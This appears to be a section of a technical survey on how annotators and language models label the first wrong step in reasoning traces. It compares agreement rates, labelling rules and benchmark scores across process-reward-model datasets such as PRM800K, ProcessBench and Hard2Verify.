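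Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. The annotators also stopped at the first mistake, so they never had to judge later steps that built on it. The result shows that people can label steps very consistently when each step is easy to check and the rule leaves little room for interpretation, but it doesn't show which condition matters more.

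### Agreement on harder problems

Zheng and colleagues gave each solution in ProcessBench to three experts, who had passed an exam and a tutorial. If the three didn't agree on the first wrong step (or on there being none), the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth expert until three gave the same answer. They discarded solutions that still had no three matching labels. The table shows how often the first three experts were unanimous, among the solutions that the researchers kept:

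| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts can agree more easily on solutions without an error, because agreeing on a faulty solution also requires them to choose the same step. Of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 26.6% needed all five experts.

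These percentages leave out the hardest cases. Overall, the first three experts were unanimous on about 66% of the kept solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all for lack of agreement, so the first three must have been unanimous on only about 46% of everything they labelled. A checker's score on ProcessBench therefore reflects its performance only on solutions that experts could agree on, which excludes many real ones.

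Agreement falls as problems get harder, which suggests that experts miss more errors in harder mathematics. Harder problems also leave more room to disagree about what needs justification. The data record a three-to-two vote the same way whether the two dissenters overlooked a miscalculation or accepted a gap in the reasoning.

Letting annotators read each other's reasons can help separate these explanations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for science questions and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*. Three people marked the first wrong step and explained the error. If they disagreed, each saw the conflicting labels and reasons, and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to revise their own labels.

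Someone who has merely missed a miscalculation should change their label once a colleague points it out, so disagreement that remains after two rounds is more likely to concern the rule or the label itself. Annotators still disagreed on a fair number of solutions at that point. Among the solutions the researchers kept, all three annotators agreed on 92.1% for inductive reasoning, 87.2% for physics, 76.2% for biology and 72.0% for mixed logical problems. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions, either because all three labels still differed or because nobody could find an error behind a wrong answer.

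This method is imperfect because an annotator may give in to a confident colleague, which makes a real disagreement look like a missed error, or may defend a bad label out of stubbornness. Still, it provides more information than a vote because the written reasons show what the annotators disagreed about.

### Screening, review and default rules

Before phase 2 of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had every labeller complete 30 test questions. Researchers had marked in advance which steps it would be reasonable to call incorrect. They admitted only labellers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In each later round, they added another 10 to 20 test problems to the work. They removed labellers whose quality fell too low and used common mistakes to prepare training material for the rest.

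The tests measure how often labellers agree with the researchers, not how often they agree with each other. Two labellers who each match the researchers on 75% of questions could disagree with each other on as many as half of them. The tests also teach labellers how the researchers read the instructions. That makes the labels more consistent, but someone who has only the published instructions may still read them differently.

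For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues relied more on review. They began with a pilot, in which they labelled three solutions themselves, went over them with the annotators and adjusted the instructions. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the longest took up to four hours. The researchers report a total of more than 500 hours for the 200 solutions.

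The solutions have about nine steps each, so the first grading took nearly ten minutes per step. PRM800K labellers were supposed to fail most steps that they couldn't confirm in about 30 seconds. The extra time and the reviews should catch many errors, and reviewers can correct an annotator who misapplies the rules. But review doesn't measure how often people would agree independently, because a reviewer who sees an existing verdict may be inclined to accept it. Review also produces one final label even where two would be defensible.

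A default rule for doubtful cases can also raise agreement. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told their three annotators to lean towards marking an error when the reasoning seemed questionable or poorly justified. The annotators agreed with each other 89% to 93% of the time on solutions to logic puzzles. The instruction probably helped, since annotators who share a doubt will then give the same label. But the label no longer distinguishes a definite error from a suspected one. A rule to mark every doubtful step as correct could produce just as much agreement, with different labels for those steps.

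### Agreement on physics traces

Yeadon and colleagues give the most detailed account of what annotators disagree about. They started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and kept the 99 that needed no image, had an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. They set nine aside for a pilot and had three models each answer the other 90 once. Dropping the defective questions left 79 questions and 237 traces.

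For the pilot, the lead author labelled nine traces as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled 18 other traces. They judged whether the final answer was right, which step was the first wrong one, how coherent the reasoning was and what type of error it contained. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed:

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement |
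|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | 0.930 |
| Whether the trace contains an error | 0.859 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 0.434 |
| Which step, allowing a difference of one | 0.643 |

Even on the final answer, the annotators all agreed on only 15 of the 18 traces. People can differ on whether a numerical answer is close enough, so the rules for the main study cover rounding. Under these rules, an answer of 0.18 doesn't automatically match a reference of 0.175.

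Agreement drops sharply when annotators have to name the first wrong step. The researchers note that neighbouring steps were often both defensible as the first error. For example, a solver might choose an unsuitable formula in one step and put numbers into it in the next. One annotator could mark the choice of formula as the error, and another the first false equation. Counting labels one step apart as a match removes some of these disagreements and raises agreement from 0.434 to 0.643, but part of that rise would happen by chance because more pairs of labels count as matching.

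In the annotators' discussion, exploration was the largest source of disagreement. An unclear rule seems to have caused this, because people could agree that a solver had tried and dropped an approach but not on whether to count it as an error. To settle the question, the researchers wrote their rule on abandoned attempts.

They also dropped two of the four fields, coherence and type of error. Annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of 103 judgements, so the field carried almost no information, and high agreement on it would have meant little. For type of error, two categories accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements.

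The main study can't show how much the new rule for exploration helped. Physicists returned 204 complete annotations of 198 traces, so at most six traces had more than one. After the researchers excluded some questions, these annotations covered 174 of the 237 traces.

Language models provided a second set of labels for all 237 traces. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each trace, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdict, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also annotated each trace separately, and Claude gave a final verdict after reading everything. On the traces that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed about the final answer in 95.6% of cases and about whether there was an error in 79.3%. Where both named a wrong step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The 51.4% seems to come from 19 matches in 37 traces, so it is only approximate.

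The lead author, a physicist, combined the two sets of labels and settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The author consulted newer models, but the decisions still depended on one person's reading of the rules. They determined the label for 42 of the 237 traces, including 16 of the 24 with a right answer and faulty reasoning. The finding that about 16% of right answers had a reasoning error therefore depends heavily on how the lead author resolved difficult cases.

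Some of the disagreement about whether a trace contains an error probably arises because annotators miss errors, since checking these derivations requires specialist knowledge and close reading. Oversight is a less likely explanation when annotators disagree about the exact step, because each has found something wrong. They may have found different errors, or marked the same error at different steps.

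### What annotators see

Labellers for PRM800K saw the final answer, while annotators for DeepMind, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify saw a full reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues had the reference answer when they built their final labels. Seeing an answer or solution can affect both the labels and how far annotators agree.

Two annotators who know that a trace's final answer is wrong will agree that it contains an error before reading it. This may account for part of the difference in agreement between DeepMind's training data and its right-answer traces, in addition to the subtlety of the errors. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that having the answer could have made subtle errors in right-answer traces easier to miss, in which case their 16% is too low.

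A reference solution can raise agreement by leading annotators to make the same mistake. If several annotators compare a trace with the same reference, they may all reject a valid but unfamiliar step. Pandit and colleagues guard against this by telling annotators that the reference is one example of a valid approach and that others may exist.

The reference answer can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues corrected the supplied answer for 14 of their 79 questions. An annotator who trusted the original answer might search a sound derivation for a mistake, or accept a faulty one because its conclusion matched that answer.

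The answer supplied in the prompt strongly affected model graders' judgments in the same study. When the prompt presented a faulty trace's own wrong answer as correct, the share of such traces they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when it gave the true answer. Presenting a wrong answer as correct for sound traces raised flagging by 58 points. The researchers did not run this test on people.

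To test how much seeing the answer affects step labels, a project could have annotators label a trace without it, then show it to them and let them revise. If the project kept both sets of labels, it could count how many judgements changed and check whether annotators mostly found errors they had missed or withdrew correct objections. This would take longer, especially on problems that annotators struggle to follow without a reference solution, but even a small sample would show the effect.

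## Reusing labels made under different rules

Developers often train on step labels that other people collected, and some combine several datasets. Many steps would get different labels depending on which of the main guidelines annotators followed. In the table, "not stated" means the published rule doesn't settle the case, and "no label" means annotators had already stopped at the first error.

| Guideline | Redundant step | False aside | Gap | Carried error | Abandoned attempt |
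|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | correct | incorrect | correct | incorrect | not stated |
| Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) | neutral | negative | negative if slow to check | no label | can be positive |
| Zheng and colleagues (ProcessBench) | not stated | incorrect | incorrect if it affects validity | no label | not stated |
| Pandit and colleagues (Hard2Verify) | correct | incorrect | incorrect if the leap is unfounded | incorrect | not stated |
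| Yeadon and colleagues | correct | incorrect | correct | no label | correct if it makes no false claim |

The false aside is the only case on which all five agree.

### Converting labels

A developer who wants two labels has to decide what to do with PRM800K's neutral steps, and with the steps after the first negative one, which have no label. In OpenAI's published record about 20! and 200,000, the solution's sixteen steps have two neutral labels, one negative label and thirteen blanks. Three reasonable conversions give very different results:

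| Neutral steps become | Blank steps become | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | left out | 2 | 1 |
| correct | incorrect | 2 | 14 |
| incorrect | left out | 0 | 3 |

Turning graded scores into correct or incorrect labels requires a cut-off. Lightman and colleagues used a large PRM to label steps for smaller models, and counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being "negative". If the PRM's probabilities are accurate, labellers would accept about three in four of the steps it scores at 25%, but the smaller models learn that all of them are incorrect. Steps scored at 19% and 1% are both labelled "correct", so the smaller models can't learn which of them was doubtful.

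The same problem arises when a label depends on sampled continuations. If 3 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the step is correct under Math-Shepherd's rule that one success is enough, but incorrect under a rule that requires at least half to succeed.

### Mixing human and automatic labels

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained one PRM on three collections for *OpenR*, an open-source toolkit for training models to reason. The collections were PRM800K, Math-Shepherd's automatic labels, and MATH-APS, a new automatically labeled collection with about 150,000 examples after cleaning. Every step in the combined data is marked plus or minus.

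For MATH-APS, a program looks for the first error by binary search. It has a model continue the solution from a point near the middle. If some continuations reach the right answer, the program looks for the error later in the solution, and otherwise it looks earlier. A plus therefore means that the model could still succeed from that point, whereas in PRM800K the labels record a person's judgement of the step. The two can easily differ:

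| Step | PRM800K's rule | Sampled continuations |
|---|---|---|
| A false remark that nothing relies on | minus | probably plus |
| A correct formula that takes a page of algebra to confirm | minus | probably plus |
| A correct first step in a problem the model can't solve | plus | minus |

A PRM trained on both kinds of label may learn to give scores that fall between the two judgements. Suppose that 40% of the examples of some kind of step have human labels, all minus, and 60% have automatic labels, all plus. The best fit to these data is a 0.6 chance of a plus, which is wrong as an estimate of either judgement. The PRM might also learn to tell the two collections apart, since their solutions came from different models, and apply a different rule to each. It would then be hard to predict which rule it would apply to a solution from a new model.

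Wang and colleagues still found the mixed PRM better than Math-Shepherd's PRM at picking the best of several solutions to MATH problems, at every budget they tried. But this test measures only final answers, and neither PRM was trained on human labels alone, so the result doesn't show whether mixing helped.

One of their examples suggests that the scores may be less reliable for locating errors. The problem gives a cubic f whose roots add up to 49 and asks for the sum of the roots of g(x) = f(x + 5). Each root of g is 5 less than a root of f, so the answer is 49 − 15 = 34. The solution's third step is the false claim that a horizontal shift doesn't change the sum, and its fourth is the resulting conclusion that the sum is 49. The mixed PRM gave these steps 0.593 and 0.182. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore accept the third step and place the first error at the fourth.

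### Datasets built from existing solutions

Some projects take their standard of correctness from existing solutions. *AutoPRM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to turn each sentence of a reference solution into a sub-question with a known answer. Another model then answers the sub-questions, and each answer counts as correct if its result matches the reference, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In the pen problem, a sub-question might ask how many pens the shop starts with. "3 + 12 = 15, so the shop starts with 36 pens" would pass because 36 matches, even though the inference is bad.

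PRMBench combines two standards within a single solution. Song and colleagues inserted faults into solutions that OpenAI's labellers had passed, so the unaltered steps met OpenAI's rules, including the 30-second limit, while the altered steps follow PRMBench's own definitions of a fault. Five volunteers checked 10% of the solutions and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

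In one altered solution, the solver correctly reduces a trigonometric expression to sin²(π/8) × sin²(3π/8). In steps 8 to 13, the solver tries a formula for the sum of two sines, then notes in step 14 that it doesn't help and gives the correct value, 1/8, in step 15. PRMBench labels all eight of these steps incorrect, on the grounds that the solver used a formula for a sum where a product was needed.

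The formula in step 9 is a true identity. The first false equation comes in step 12, where the solver forgets to halve two angles. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators should therefore mark step 12, and OpenAI's labellers might have rated the original proposal "Great". Song and colleagues count a PRM as failing if it accepts any of the eight steps.

### Models that label from a written rubric

Researchers now often have a language model label the steps using a written rubric. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) did this for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The language model QwQ-32B was shown the right answer and labelled 109,664 steps GOOD or BAD. A step is BAD by default, and GOOD only if it makes a verifiable contribution. Restating the question is therefore BAD, and so is a claim that the retrieved documents don't support, even if it is true. QwQ-32B also labelled the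 steps after an error, because a model can recover from a failed search by trying a different one.

The researchers checked these labels in two ways. They labelled 50 traces themselves using the same criteria, and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 apply the same rubric to 500 samples, 499 of which produced usable labels:

| Type of step | Samples | Agreement | κ |
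|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 80.6% | 0.61 |

Kim and colleagues say agreement on reasoning steps is low because it is subjective whether a step provides new, useful information. OpenAI's labellers had to make much the same judgement when choosing between Great and Okay. The low agreement matters little for this training set, where only 0.5% of the steps are pure reasoning. But nearly every step in a mathematical trace is reasoning, so the overall figures of 81% and 84% may not apply to mathematics.

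Both checks used the same criteria as QwQ-32B, so they test whether the model applied the criteria consistently, not whether the criteria are right. A rubric that failed every step containing the digit 7 would also produce almost perfect agreement. Whether a rule is right depends on what the labels are for. Failing unsupported claims makes sense if the goal is to answer from documents, but it would mislabel many steps if the goal is to record whether each step is true.

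Training results give some independent evidence that the labels are useful. When Kim and colleagues used the PRM's verdicts to help choose training examples, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 32.7% to 34.5%, averaged over five sets of questions. The share fell to 31.4% when they gave the verdicts more weight, and was 33.4% at a still higher weight. These results don't show which of the rubric's rules are responsible for the gain. Someone could test that by changing one rule, relabeling the steps and training again.

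An audit can also check the reasons behind a label. In *Beyond the First Error*, people reviewed a language model's labels together with its explanations, and counted a label as right only if both were reasonable. This catches correct labels given for bad reasons. But the auditors saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Other recent prompts contain rules that would cause trouble if someone merged the labels:

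- *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) has a model list only new errors, and only those it is certain about. In the shopping trace that begins with 4 × 3 = 13, it should list one error, while Hard2Verify's annotators would fail three steps. An unlisted step may be correct, carry an earlier error or contain a mistake that the model wasn't sure of.
- *STEPS* (2026) has a model mark the segment just before an omission. Hard2Verify's annotators instead fail the later step that draws the incomplete conclusion. The two rules can put the same missing case at different places in a proof.

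A human marker and a model can identify the same mistake in an exam answer and still give different marks. In an example from *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a wrong substitution as a minor slip, gave credit for the later working and awarded 4 marks out of 5. The human marker awarded 1 because the substitution invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it. They disagreed about how much credit to give work that carries an error forward, so a more accurate model wouldn't remove the disagreement.

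### Comparing scores across benchmarks

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. On both benchmarks, the model must find the first wrong step, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones. On Hard2Verify, it accepted 56% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in 28% of the faulty ones.

Differences other than harder mathematics may also contribute to the drop. Hard2Verify's solutions come from stronger models, whose errors may be subtler, and 78.5% of its material is open-ended, compared with 10.3% of ProcessBench. The labelling rules also differ, and how they treat gaps can change which step counts as the first error. A PRM that accepts a true but poorly justified step will lose more points under the stricter rule. Chujie Zheng, the first author of ProcessBench, also helped develop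 this PRM, so its training may reflect a standard closer to ProcessBench's.

The harmonic mean can also make a drop look large, because it is low whenever either accuracy is low. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, where it accepted 98% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 1% of the faulty ones. The ordinary average of those two accuracies is 49.

Even with the same solutions and labels, a model's score depends on how researchers ask it to find the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues tried asking for that step directly, and also asking the model to judge every step and then taking the first one it marked wrong. The second method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. To isolate the effect of the labelling rule, annotators would have to label the same solutions under both benchmarks' rules.

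A model can find the labelled step without understanding the error. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, give three examples of this. In one, about counting handshakes, the model picked the same step as the human annotator but misunderstood the problem, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. They don't report how often this happens.

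They therefore required a model to correct the solution as well as locate the error. They also accepted an answer one step away from the human label, which makes lucky guesses more likely. In a ten-step solution, a random guess matches the label 10% of the time, but comes within one step 28% of the time if the error is equally likely to be at any step.

Tang and colleagues applied this stricter test to PRM800K and ProcessBench. PRM800K and one part of ProcessBench both use MATH problems, but the scores were far apart:

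| Model | PRM800K | ProcessBench, MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 23.7 | 50.9 |
| o1-mini | 34.0 | 81.1 |

The source of the problems can't explain this gap, but the labelling rule may explain part of it. In PRM800K, the first step labelled negative can be true but badly explained, and a model looking for a mathematical error has good reason to pass it. The solutions also differ. OpenAI chose many of its solutions because they had misled a PRM, and split them into single lines. ProcessBench's steps are longer, so being one step off in PRM800K means being off by less text.
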